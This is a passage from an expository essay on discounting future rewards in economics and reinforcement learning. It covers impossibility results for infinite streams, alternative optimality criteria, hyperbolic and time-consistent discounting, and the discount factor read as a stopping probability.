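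3. Take a larger number q. The stream x(q) has all the 1s of x(p) and infinitely many more, while y(p) has just one more. By finite anonymity, we can move this extra 1 to a date where x(q) also has a 1, without changing the score of y(p). By strong Pareto, x(q) then scores higher than y(p). The gap for q therefore lies wholly above the gap for p.
4. Every real number p now has its own separate gap on the number line, and each gap contains at least one fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the scores can't exist.

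Nothing in this proof adds up an infinite sum. The difficulty is that there are too many streams to score while respecting both conditions.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that if we give up the score and ask only for a ranking, a complete ranking satisfying both conditions exists. He started from the comparisons that the two conditions require and extended them to all other pairs of streams. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them.

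Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that we can't avoid this, assuming only finite anonymity and a weaker Pareto condition, under which a stream is better if it is better at every date. Any complete ranking that satisfies both is so irregular that, if we drew two streams at random, the probability that the first is at least as good as the second would be undefined. Nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, or prove that one exists from the weaker axioms that suffice for almost all of formal economics. Zame also claimed that almost all pairs of streams would have to be ties. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction to the paper, gave a counterexample to that claim and confirmed that his other results stand.

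Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He considered streams of 0s and 1s and a Pareto condition that applies only when one stream improves on another at infinitely many dates. He compares the result to learning that a treasure exists and that no one will ever find it, an image he borrows from the mathematician Hermann Weyl.

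A usable rule therefore has to leave some pairs of streams unranked, treat some dates unequally, or overlook some improvements.

### Criteria without discounting

The simplest alternative is to add up the rewards over a finite horizon of T steps, weighting them equally, and ignore all later rewards. Under the overtaking criterion, which has no such cut-off, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total is never lower than the other's.

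The average reward is the running total divided by the number of steps, in the limit as the number of steps grows. Another option, from the mathematician David Blackwell's 1962 work, is to keep the discount factor γ and let it approach 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ above some threshold and below 1. Two reward streams can be compared in the same way.

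These criteria, and ordinary discounting, give different answers on simple streams:

| Stream A | Stream B | Total over 10 steps | Overtaking | Average reward | γ = 0.9 | All γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, … | A | A | A | A | A |
| 10, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | A | A | tie | A | A |
| 1, 1, 1, … | 3 for ten steps, then 0 | B | A | A | B | A |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0.5, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | B | no ranking | tie | A | A |

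In the third row, a short horizon and a low γ both lead to choosing a brief burst of reward followed by nothing. Stream A has the higher discounted return only when γ is above about 0.96.

The last row comes from Jonsson's *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems* (2017). If we replace the 0.5 with any number c between 0 and 2, stream A is ahead by 2 − c after every odd step and behind by c after every even step, so neither stream overtakes the other. Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 11 would reverse the choice. Overtaking satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, but it leaves pairs like this one unranked. In *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (2007), Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero proved that we can't turn overtaking into a score either.

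Average reward has a different weakness. It ignores any finite gain confined to finitely many steps, however large, because the gain is divided by an ever larger number of steps. In the last row, both averages are 1, and they would still be 1 if c were a million. Discounting registers every gain but gives more weight to early ones, whereas average reward treats all dates alike.

The obvious repair is to break ties between streams with the same average. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, require an optimal policy to have the highest average reward and, among policies with that average, the highest bias. The bias is the sum of each reward's difference from the average. The streams 10, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, … both average 1, but the first has a bias of 9 and the second a bias of 0, so the first ranks higher.

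When rewards alternate, that sum doesn't settle on one value, but we can still take the long-run average of the difference between the streams' running totals. This is the average overtaking criterion. In Jonsson's example, the difference alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average is 1 − c. Stream A is better if c is less than 1, and stream B if c is more than 1.

Even this criterion has a trace of impatience. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the first stream's running total is ahead half the time. Finite anonymity allows this, since it takes infinitely many swaps to turn one stream into the other. We might try to require that such pairs be equally good, but Lauwers shows that this leads to a contradiction if we also want strong Pareto and stationarity:

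1. Swap the first two entries of 1, 0, 1, 0, … to get 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which must be as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, ….
2. Both begin with 0. By stationarity we can drop that shared first entry, which leaves 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … equally good.
3. But 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … at the first date and equal to it at all the others, so it is strictly better than 0, 1, 0, 1, ….
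4. We have already assumed that 0, 1, 0, 1, … is as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so steps 2 and 3 can't both be true.

### Why finite decision problems are easier

A reinforcement learning agent only has to choose among the policies available to it, not rank every conceivable stream of rewards. The proof above needed a separate stream for every real number between 0 and 1, but a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. The expected rewards under such a policy quickly settle into a repeating pattern.

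Jonsson shows that average overtaking can rank any two streams that these fixed policies produce. He also considers other rankings that satisfy finite anonymity, strong Pareto and three further conditions, including stationarity. If one of these policies is the best of them under one such ranking, it is also the best under average overtaking.

A Blackwell-optimal policy always exists in these finite models too. In the bus engine example, a manager with a worn engine can keep it forever, which is worth 0.2/(1 − γ), or replace engines whenever they wear out, which is worth

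−0.5 + γ(4 − γ) / [2(1 − γ)(2 + γ)]

Setting the two values equal gives 23γ = 14, so γ is about 0.61, the same threshold as before. The values cross nowhere else, so replacement is Blackwell optimal.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) describes the general argument. The value of each fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios either coincide everywhere or cross finitely often. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a last crossing, and the best policy stays the same between that point and 1. This policy also has the highest average reward, a result of Blackwell's that *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) restates.

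With infinitely many plans there may be no last crossing. Lauwers gives the example of a forest that can yield 0.25 to every generation forever. Alternatively, the first n generations can take only 0.1 each and the next n can take 1 each, after which the forest is gone and every later generation gets 0. If we scale the discount weights to add up to 1, the steady plan is worth 0.25 at any γ, while the destructive plan can be worth about 0.30 if n is chosen to suit γ. The best n is 79 at γ = 0.99, which destroys the forest after 158 generations, and 798 at γ = 0.999, which destroys it after 1,596.

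Raising γ postpones the destruction but never prevents it, and no plan is best for all γ near 1. The steady plan has the higher average, and its total overtakes that of any destructive plan after about 4.4n generations. Even a very patient discounter therefore chooses differently here from someone who doesn't discount.

Even in a finite model, we can know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. In Jonsson's example with c between 1 and 2, stream B is better when γ is above 2/c − 1, which is 0.33 for c = 1.5, 0.82 for c = 1.1 and 0.98 for c = 1.01. The problem has only three states and one real choice, yet moving c closer to 1 brings the threshold as close to 1 as we like, so no single γ below 1 is safe for all finite problems.

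Allamigeon and colleagues can get a general bound only by assuming that rewards are whole numbers and that transition probabilities are fractions with a known common denominator. Even then, 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold can be on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states. For 60 states, that is an effective horizon of roughly a million steps. Algorithms also take longer to solve a discounted problem as 1/(1 − γ) grows, so setting γ extremely high as a precaution makes them much slower.

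Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) also point out, in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, that even if we know the value of γ above which one particular policy stays optimal, solving the problem at a higher γ may give us a different policy. That policy ties with the first at exactly the γ we chose and is worse at all nearby values. A learning agent has a harder problem because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Naik and colleagues observe that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which is part of what the agent has to find out. They would rather have the agent maximise average reward directly, and algorithms for doing so exist.

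### How far divergence justifies discounting

In tasks that end after a limited number of steps, the sum of rewards cannot diverge, so practitioners who discount there must have a reason other than keeping the sum finite.

The argument shows that the plain sum is a poor objective for endless tasks, but not that the objective must be a discounted sum. In a finite model, average reward with a tie-breaking rule can rank every fixed policy, and swapping the dates of finitely many rewards doesn't affect the ranking.

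The economists' theorems are a bigger problem for someone who wants one rule for all possible futures. Greaves collects several replies in defense of a zero discount rate. Christian Gollier questions why we need a best plan when we can often tell that one plan improves on another. This helps less if the two plans' sums don't converge. Others reply that the human race will eventually die out, so real streams of welfare are finite and we shouldn't base our ethics on paradoxes about infinite ones.

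Someone might still accept continuity as a claim about value because they think a minute gain to everyone in the future shouldn't outweigh a catastrophe now, however long the future lasts. That would be a moral reason to discount, and a stronger one than the awkwardness of infinite sums, but it wouldn't settle how much to discount. Partha Dasgupta replies that any positive rate, however small, satisfies the theorems. Greaves thinks this reply is perhaps the most powerful in practice, and gives the example of a δ of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, which would make no difference to any policy.

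The same reply applies to γ. With rewards no larger than 1, the return can't exceed 100 at γ = 0.99 or a million at γ = 0.999999, and both limits are finite. An engineer who chooses the lower γ needs a further reason, such as the extra computation the higher one requires or a real chance that the task will stop.

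## If the future is discounted, must the rate be constant?

Setting δ at zero already makes the rate constant, so this question arises only for those who discount the future. How steeply they should discount is a separate question from whether the rate should be constant, and economists have mostly accepted steep discounting as long as the rate is constant. On the standard view, a rational person may halve the value of a pleasure for the first day of delay, but she must then halve it again for each further day.

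### How a convenience became a norm

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the constant rate in 1937 and gave no argument for it beyond simplicity. He stressed how arbitrary his assumptions were, and wrote that the idea of such work influencing ethical judgements of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists." Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* traces how the constant rate became a standard of rationality anyway.

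In 1955 Robert Strotz asked when a person who keeps reconsidering her spending plan will still want to follow it. Economists widely took his theorem to prove that she will only if she discounts at a constant rate. Axioms for discounting followed, with Koopmans's 1960 postulates among the earliest, and in 1982 Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein produced a set of five. Four of these are common conditions for having a well-defined utility function, so someone who rejects them rejects far more than exponential discounting. The fifth, stationarity, makes the discount exponential. In a 2016 textbook, Sanjit Dhami calls the set the "axioms of rationality for time discounting."

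### Where the choice flips

Suppose someone who discounts at a constant rate can have $100 now or $110 in a week, and treat a dollar as a unit of welfare. In Callender's example, she halves the value of money for each week of delay, so she values the $110 at $55 and takes the $100. If both payments move a week further away, she compares $50 with $27.50. The ratio between the two values stays the same however far both payments are moved.

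Another person halves the value of a payment for the first week of delay and takes nothing off for later weeks. She also takes $100 today over $110 in a week, which is worth $55 to her now. But when both payments are a week further away, she values them at $50 and $55, so she prefers to wait for the $110.

With a hyperbolic discount the change is more gradual. Let the weight at a delay of t weeks be 1/(1 + 0.2t), and compare it with a constant weekly factor of 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Both discounters value $110 next week at $91.67, but they disagree about later weeks:

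| Weeks until the $100 | Constant: $100 | Constant: $110 a week later | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | 100.00 | 91.67 |
| 4 | 48.23 | 44.21 | 55.56 | 55.00 |
| 6 | 33.49 | 30.70 | 45.45 | 45.83 |
| 10 | 16.15 | 14.80 | 33.33 | 34.38 |

The hyperbolic discounter's choice flips at five weeks, where both options are worth exactly $50 to her.

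She makes all these comparisons today, so she hasn't yet changed her mind. Whether she reverses her choice depends on what she prefers in week 10, when the $100 is available immediately. If she then measures delay from that week, she again values the $110 at $91.67 and takes the $100 she had planned to pass up.

A trader could profit from this. Suppose the person whose discount rate falls with delay owns a claim to $100 in week 10. Today she would pay up to about $1 to swap it for $110 in week 11, and in week 10 she would pay up to $8.33 to swap back. She ends up with the $100 she started with, minus both fees. The trader can't do this to the constant discounter, who never prefers the $110.

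### Stationarity, consistency and time invariance

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the conditions that this story conflates. In the table, (x, t + a) is a reward x that arrives a weeks after date t, and ~ₜ means that the person is indifferent between two options when judging at date t. Each condition must hold for all rewards, dates and delays.

| Condition | What moves | Definition |
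|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | the rewards | (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, t′ + a) ~ₜ (y, t′ + b) |
| Dynamic consistency | the date of judgement | (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, t + a) ~ₜ′ (y, t + b) |
| Time invariance | both together | (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, t′ + a) ~ₜ′ (y, t′ + b) |

Stationarity concerns the preferences you hold at a single date. Dynamic consistency compares your preferences now and later about the same rewards on the same dates. Under time invariance, your preferences depend on how long you have to wait, not on the calendar date.

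Halevy proves that any two of these conditions imply the third. For example, suppose someone satisfies dynamic consistency and time invariance and today prefers $100 now to $110 in a week. By time invariance, in week 10 she will prefer $100 that day to $110 a week later. By dynamic consistency, she must already have that preference today. So today she ranks the distant pair the same way as the near one, as stationarity requires.

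The result also shows that the usual case against hyperbolic discounting must assume time invariance, because breaking stationarity leads to a reversal only if time invariance holds. Someone who says today that she will wait for the $110 in week 11, and still wants to wait when week 10 comes, has broken stationarity without giving the trader a way to exploit her.

Stationarity also has little appeal by itself. Callender imagines a diner who would rather have fish, vegetables and then fish on three successive nights than vegetables, fish and then vegetables. If an extra night of fish is added to the start of both sequences, stationarity over whole sequences requires her to keep the same preference. But she may dislike the first sequence now because it has fish two nights running. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

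### What people do when asked twice

Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Richard Thaler reported this pattern in 1981, and later studies have often found it. The pattern violates stationarity, and researchers commonly treat it as evidence of inconsistency, but to observe inconsistency itself they have to ask the same person again later.

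Halevy did this with first-year economics students in Vancouver. Each chose between an earlier payment and one a week later: $10 against amounts from $9.90 to $11, and $100 against amounts from $99 to $110. The earlier payment was either immediate or four weeks away, and after four weeks the students chose again. More than half were consistent. Three quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences, as did about half of the inconsistent ones. Using stationarity as a test for consistency would have misclassified roughly a third of the students.

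Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, ran a field experiment with 240 people in rural Nigeria. Participants divided vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and also between two and three months from now. Two months later they divided vouchers between the second pair of dates again, which by then were tomorrow and a month away. Dynamic consistency failed for 43.4% of them, but only 24.2% broke both consistency and stationarity. The other 19.2% broke consistency but not stationarity, so by Halevy's result they must have broken time invariance. Even among those who broke both consistency and stationarity, nearly half shifted towards the present in one comparison and towards the future in the other, which is not what hyperbolic discounting predicts.

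People who broke consistency alone had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth over the two months than the other participants. Someone who has lost her savings may have good reason to want money sooner than she had planned. Callender notes that more participants broke time invariance than broke either of the other conditions. Economists had usually assumed time invariance without testing it, so decades of results on stationarity don't show that people reverse their plans.

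### The best argument for a constant rate

Callender sets out to build the best case he can for exponential discounting before rejecting it. The argument is:

1. It is irrational to have preferences that others can exploit, so preferences should be dynamically consistent.
2. It is irrational to care about a mere position in time, so preferences should be time invariant.
3. Dynamic consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity.
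4. Stationarity and the other four axioms imply exponential discounting.

The last two steps are mathematics, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject one of the starting principles or background axioms.

Callender doubts that being exploitable makes a person irrational. The trader above has to know that the customer will change her mind, and at what prices, and few of us ever meet anyone who knows this. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* also describes a tiny inconsistency, in which someone discounts by 5% at every step except one, where she discounts by 4.99%. It would be strange to call her irrational because a perfectly informed trader could exploit the difference.

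This example shows that inconsistency comes in degrees. A person can also frustrate her own plans when no trader is involved. Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* compares two people who never exercise in the morning. The exponential discounter never sets an alarm, while the hyperbolic discounter sets one and then ignores it.

Callender also objects to requiring consistency because people change. If someone explained her bright orange car by saying she had wanted one ten years ago, we would find her strange rather than rational. One could require only that her deepest preferences stay fixed, such as a preference for whichever flavour of ice cream she enjoys most at the time. Callender replies that nobody could test such a theory, because we can always redescribe a change of mind as an unchanged deeper preference.

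Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, gives a more precise answer using a model in which tastes can change, as when one government replaces another, while the schedule of discounts stays fixed. The discount rate is constant if the relative weights of future periods don't change when the decision date moves, even if the ranking of outcomes does. The owner of the orange car can stop liking orange without violating this condition.

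Britain's schedule, as Webb describes it, breaks the condition. It applied 3.5% to the first 30 years of delay, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that. Suppose officials must choose between £100 million in year 40 and £103.2 million in year 41. The schedule discounts the extra year at 3%, so the later sum is worth £100.2 million in year 40 and they choose it. Fifteen years later, the sums are 25 and 26 years away, and the rate for the extra year is 3.5%. The later sum is now worth £99.7 million in year 40, so their successors choose the earlier one.

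### Can we separate time from what happens in it?

Time invariance looks absurd when applied to everything people want, since birthdays, wars and financial crises all have dates. Its defenders therefore restrict it to pure time preference. Callender argues that this restriction leaves nothing relevant to us. He once drove a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank, and because he is ageing, he now thinks about roofs and solar panels in the same way. Ageing is tied to the increase of entropy, which gives time much of its apparent direction. Moving everything in the world forward a year, ageing included, only renames the dates, but leaving anything out of the move changes something people may reasonably care about.

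Miller, Norton and Latham argue in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* that anyone who can deliberate also ages, because deliberation needs records of the past, and records and ageing both depend on the increase of entropy. They also report that measured time preferences vary with how people are asked to answer. When researchers asked people how far they agreed with statements about a disliked meal, most preferred it to be yesterday rather than tomorrow. When people answered with a slider, the vast majority put the meal in the future, perhaps because moving the slider made them feel that they could still avoid it.

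Greene replies that the argument from arbitrariness doesn't depend on pure preferences. If it is irrational to choose a fish and chip shop because it may give you food poisoning, it is still irrational to choose it both for that reason and because it is cheap. Likewise, nearness can be a bad reason even when it is mixed with good ones. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, adds that someone can give a good reason too much weight, for instance by overestimating how unpleasant waiting will be. He also argues that the norm still applies to someone even if it is hard for us to find out what she prefers.

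These replies save the principle, but they don't help an economist who wants to defend a constant positive rate. Greene points out that if position in time is arbitrary, the right rate is zero. And if different people may discount at different rates, it's unclear why one person must keep the same rate over time. Greene concludes that we should either not discount at all or allow discount functions of any shape.

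Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, offers a way to defend discounting at a constant rate. He distinguishes whether an event is past, present or future from its calendar date. If your ranking of fixed events shouldn't change as the present moves, you get dynamic consistency. If the calendar date shouldn't matter, you get time invariance. Both kinds of neutrality let you care about the interval between two rewards, so the rate can be positive.

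Callender doesn't claim that this settles the matter, since worries remain about how people and the world change. He likes Katie Steele's suggestion for dealing with calendar dates, which is to treat champagne on your birthday as a different good from champagne the day after, and to reflect the difference in their utilities. A discount rate of zero would require the stronger principle that intervals don't matter either. The longer draft suggests that this would mean criticising what people want, not just whether their preferences are consistent.

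### Falling rates tied to the calendar

A person can discount at a falling rate and still be consistent if she attaches the weights to dates instead of delays. If she fixes the hyperbolic weights from the table to the calendar, week 10 always has a weight of 1/3 and week 11 a weight of 1/3.2. As the weeks pass, she drops the dates that are over and keeps the other weights. When week 10 arrives, the ratio between its weight and week 11's is unchanged, so she waits for the $110 as planned.

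She gives up time invariance, so her choice between the same amounts after the same delays can depend on the week in which she makes it. In week 0 she takes $100 over $110 a week later, but in week 10 she waits for the $110. Her weekly discount factor rises from 0.83 in week 0 to 0.94 in week 10 and 0.99 in week 100, so she becomes more patient over time.

Some economists defend consistent hyperbolic discounting of this kind. Callender mentions the life cycle as one motive, since a person who expects to die within 35 years may want a rate that changes as she ages. Group decisions are another motive. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that a society's preferences can't be stationary when nobody dictates them, but can be consistent if the society abandons time invariance. Suppose two equally weighted members use yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. Their average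 discount weight falls by 5.5% in the first year but by only about 1.1% in the fifty-first, because by then the impatient member's weight is close to zero. The group will revise its plans if it restarts the average each year, but not if it keeps the original weights for each calendar year.

### An agent with one unchanging rule

Reinforcement learning agents usually apply the same discounting rule at every step, which makes their discounting time-invariant. Let D(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away, with D(0) = 1. The agent trades off rewards t and t + 1 steps away at the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t). After t steps, the same rewards are zero and one step away, and the ratio is D(1)/D(0). If the agent is never to revise the trade-off, these ratios must be equal for every t. Calling their common value γ, we get D(1) = γ, D(2) = γ² and, in general, D(t) = γᵗ, which is exponential discounting. Feigenbaum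 (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, similarly finds that in models of household saving, preferences can be both consistent over time and discounted relative to the present only when the discount is exponential.

The bus engine shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the manager gives this period a weight of 1, the next a weight of 0.1, and each later period 10% less than the one before. With a worn engine, keeping it now and replacing it next period is worth 0.2 + 0.1 × 4.31 = 0.63, while replacing it now is worth −0.5 + 0.1 × 5.34 = 0.03. So the manager keeps the engine and plans to replace it next period. But next period the manager makes the same calculation and puts off the replacement again, so the engine is never replaced. Under the original weights, never replacing it is worth 0.40, less than the 0.63 the manager planned on.

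If the weights are tied to calendar periods, the manager carries out the plan and replaces the engine in the next period. The agent then needs to know the date, because the best action in the same state changes over time. An engineer can include the date in the state, but this makes the problem larger.

Callender's objections are weaker against such an agent than against a person. Its reward function normally stays the same, so it has no new tastes to accommodate. Anyone with a copy of the program could also predict when it will reverse its choices, which makes exploitation a more realistic danger. But the case for a constant rate still depends on the designer's decision to use the same rule at every step, and Pitis's axioms allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action.

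Consistency also doesn't help the designer choose the factor, because two managers with different constant factors can both follow their plans exactly. With γ = 0.5, the manager keeps the worn engine forever, as the procrastinator does, but never plans to replace it. With γ = 0.9, the manager replaces it at once.

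## Is the discount factor a chance that the process will end?

If the bus route has a one-in-ten chance of closing after each period, the manager collects the first period's profit for certain, the second's with probability 0.9, the third's with probability 0.81, and so on. A manager who wants the largest expected total, and doesn't care when the money arrives, should therefore set γ, which consistency alone couldn't determine, to 0.9.

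In general, let a process stop with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does, and pay nothing after it stops. Let N be the number of rewards the agent collects. The reward that comes t steps after the first one arrives only if the process survives t chances to stop, which has probability γᵗ. So

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N] = Σ P(N > t) × E[Rₜ₊₁] = Σ γᵗ E[Rₜ₊₁]

The left side is the undiscounted total reward in a process that ends, and the right side is the discounted return in the same process without stopping. We can multiply the two terms in the middle only because stopping doesn't depend on the state or the action.

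If 1 − γ is the chance that the process stops at each step, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the average number of steps before it stops, and the half-life is roughly the number of steps after which there is a 50% chance that it has stopped.

The equality holds only for averages. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is exactly 10. If the process instead has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted total averages 10, but it is 1 a tenth of the time and more than 10 about a third of the time. Someone who dislikes risk would not treat the fixed return and the uncertain total as the same.

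### Shapley's stopping games

The idea goes back to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who studied two-player games in *Stochastic Games* (1953). The players choose actions at the same time, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Their choices determine both the payment and the chances of moving to each next position. A Markov decision process is the one-player version.

Hansen, Koucký and colleagues explain in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) that the payoff in Shapley's original model was the plain sum of the payments. To keep the sum finite, Shapley required some chance that play would end after every pair of actions in every position. He then observed that one could instead let play continue forever and multiply the payment at time t by γᵗ.

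*Shapley's Stochastic Games*, lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), gives a bound on the expected total payment. If s is the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the game and M is the largest payment, the expected total can't exceed M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s. This is the earlier bound R/(1 − γ) with M in place of R and s in place of 1 − γ. When Dean Gillette studied endless games with average payoffs in 1957, he called them games "with zero stop probabilities."

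### Random resets

A process can also restart instead of ending. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, use this device to turn a discounted problem into an average-reward problem. After each step, the process returns to its starting point with probability 1 − γ and otherwise carries on as usual. The resets cut its history into independent cycles. A cycle lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and its expected total reward is the discounted value V of the starting state. The long-run average is the reward per cycle divided by the length of a cycle:

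average reward = V ÷ 1/(1 − γ) = (1 − γ)V

We can check this on the bus engine. Suppose γ = 0.9, each reset supplies a low-mileage engine, and the manager replaces worn engines. The engine has low mileage in 69% of periods and high mileage in 31%, so the average reward is 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.53. The discounted value at low mileage was 5.34, and multiplying it by 1 − γ, or 0.1, also gives about 0.53.

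The real depot has no resets, so the manager has to pay for every new engine and the same policy averages only 0.5. This difference explains why a low γ leads to neglect. At γ = 0.6, a reset brings a free engine every 2.5 periods on average, so it isn't worth paying 0.5 for one.

*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) describes another construction, in which stopping freezes the process and the agent receives its latest reward forever. With a constant stopping probability, the expected long-run average is again (1 − γ)V. The same discounted sum therefore fits an agent that maximizes its total reward before the process ends, its average reward in a world that keeps restarting, or only its reward at a random final moment. A designer's use of the sum doesn't show which of these interpretations, if any, the designer holds.

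### A probability in place of a preference

Someone who thinks δ should be zero can consistently accept the stopping interpretation, because every reward that arrives has full weight and γᵗ is only the probability that it arrives. Sidgwick's principle allowed for this, since he thought a present good could be preferable because it was more certain.

Stern's δ of 0.1% a year is also justified as a chance that the process will end, in this case through human extinction. It implies about a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century, and the welfare of people alive then counts in full if they exist. Stern was right to leave climate change out of this risk, because climate policy can reduce that danger, and the reduction should count as a benefit of the policy. Including the danger in the discount rate would treat it as fixed and give later people less weight because of it, which would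 make prevention look less worthwhile.

Stern's hazard is also far smaller than the 1% per step implied by γ = 0.99. At ten steps a second, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per step.

### Does the hazard exist?

If 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at each step, we can test it by counting how often the process ends, whereas we couldn't show that a preference is false. At γ = 0.99, only about one run in 23,000 should last 1,000 steps. A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second would almost never work for two minutes without stopping. I doubt that any engineer who chooses 0.99 for such a robot expects this, so most of the gap between γ and 1 must have some other explanation.

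Some tasks end at random, as when a player's character dies in a video game or a patient leaves a course of treatment. But a simulator of such a task usually includes the ending already. If it stops with probability h after each step and the agent also discounts by γ, the effective discount factor is γ(1 − h). With h at 1% and γ at 0.99, that is 0.9801, so the effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100. If the risk of ending is the only reason to discount, the right γ in this simulator is 1.

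Depreciation can similarly be mistaken for a reason to discount future rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, Dohmen and Trivedi (2023) consider a used-car dealership that may close after any step and whose stock loses value at a constant rate. Let λ be the chance of staying open and γ the share of its value that a car keeps each step. They prove that depreciation multiplies the value of every policy by the same number, 1/(1 − λγ), so the best policy is the same as if cars held their value. The dealer should therefore discount future purchases by λ, to account for the risk of closure, rather than by λγ.

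A real hazard also tends to depend on what the agent does, so a fixed γ can be badly wrong. Suppose that if the company runs a worn bus engine, it has a 40% chance of closing after that period, perhaps because of an accident, and that every other choice has a 5% chance of the same outcome. The table gives the values of two policies when the engine is worn at the start.

| Treatment of the hazard | Never replace | Replace whenever worn |
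|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Fixed γ = 0.95 | 4.00 | 9.32 |
| Actual hazards | 0.50 | 9.32 |

A manager who estimated the hazard from worn engines and applied that estimate to every policy would keep running worn engines. The higher factor leads to the right choice here, but the value of neglect calculated with it is eight times the true value. Neither factor gives the manager a reason to replace an engine to keep the company open, because a fixed factor implies the same hazard under every policy.

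Shapley's model doesn't have this problem. As Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, he noted that stopping probabilities could depend on the state and on the players' actions. More recently, *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) proves that an equilibrium exists when the discount depends on the state and both players can also choose to stop.

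When an agent's actions affect the chance that the process ends, the designer must also decide what value to assign to ending. The stopping interpretation assigns zero. An agent that loses 1 at every step then has a reason to end the process as soon as it can, to avoid further losses. Recursive games, a model by Hugh Everett that Hansen and colleagues also describe, assign a separate payoff to each way of ending.

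### When the hazard is unknown

So far the hazard was a known number. Suppose instead that it is constant but the agent doesn't know how high it is. In continuous time, a hazard of λ gives a probability e^(−λt) of surviving to time t. If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones, the expected survival probability is

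∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic weight, which Peter Sozou derived this way in 1998. The underlying hazard never changes, but the discount rate falls because a process that has lasted a long time probably had a low hazard all along. After surviving to time t, the agent should expect a hazard of k/(1 + kt).

With a mean hazard of 1% per step, the difference soon becomes large:

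| Steps | Survival, hazard known | Survival, hazard unknown | Expected hazard after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.09 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 0.01 | 0.01% |

An agent with these beliefs doesn't have to reverse its plans. With k at 0.2 per week, it gives each date the same weight as the consistent hyperbolic discounter did, so it also plans to wait for $110 in week 11 instead of taking $100 in week 10, and it keeps to the plan. Here the weights are tied to dates because each one is the chance that an offer will last until that date. If both offers are still open in week 10, the agent has learned that the hazard is probably low, and it gives the $110 a 94% chance of lasting the extra week.

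The agent reverses its choice only if it forgets what it has learned and returns to its original estimate of the hazard. Sozou's model can therefore explain why a person is more patient about distant rewards than about near ones, but not why she would abandon her plan in week 10 if nothing has happened except that the offers survived. She would have reason to start from her original estimate each time if every new offer came from a different stranger, but then she would be judging a new offer rather than changing her mind about an old one.

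Uncertainty about the hazard can also bring back the infinite sums that discounting was supposed to remove. An exponential distribution over hazards gives hyperbolic weights, and their sum is infinite because the distribution leaves too much probability on hazards close to zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) use the more general gamma distribution, which gives weights of 1/(1 + t/β)^α. They prove that the value is finite for bounded rewards if α is above 1, a condition the exponential distribution narrowly misses because its α is exactly 1.

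### Uncertain interest rates

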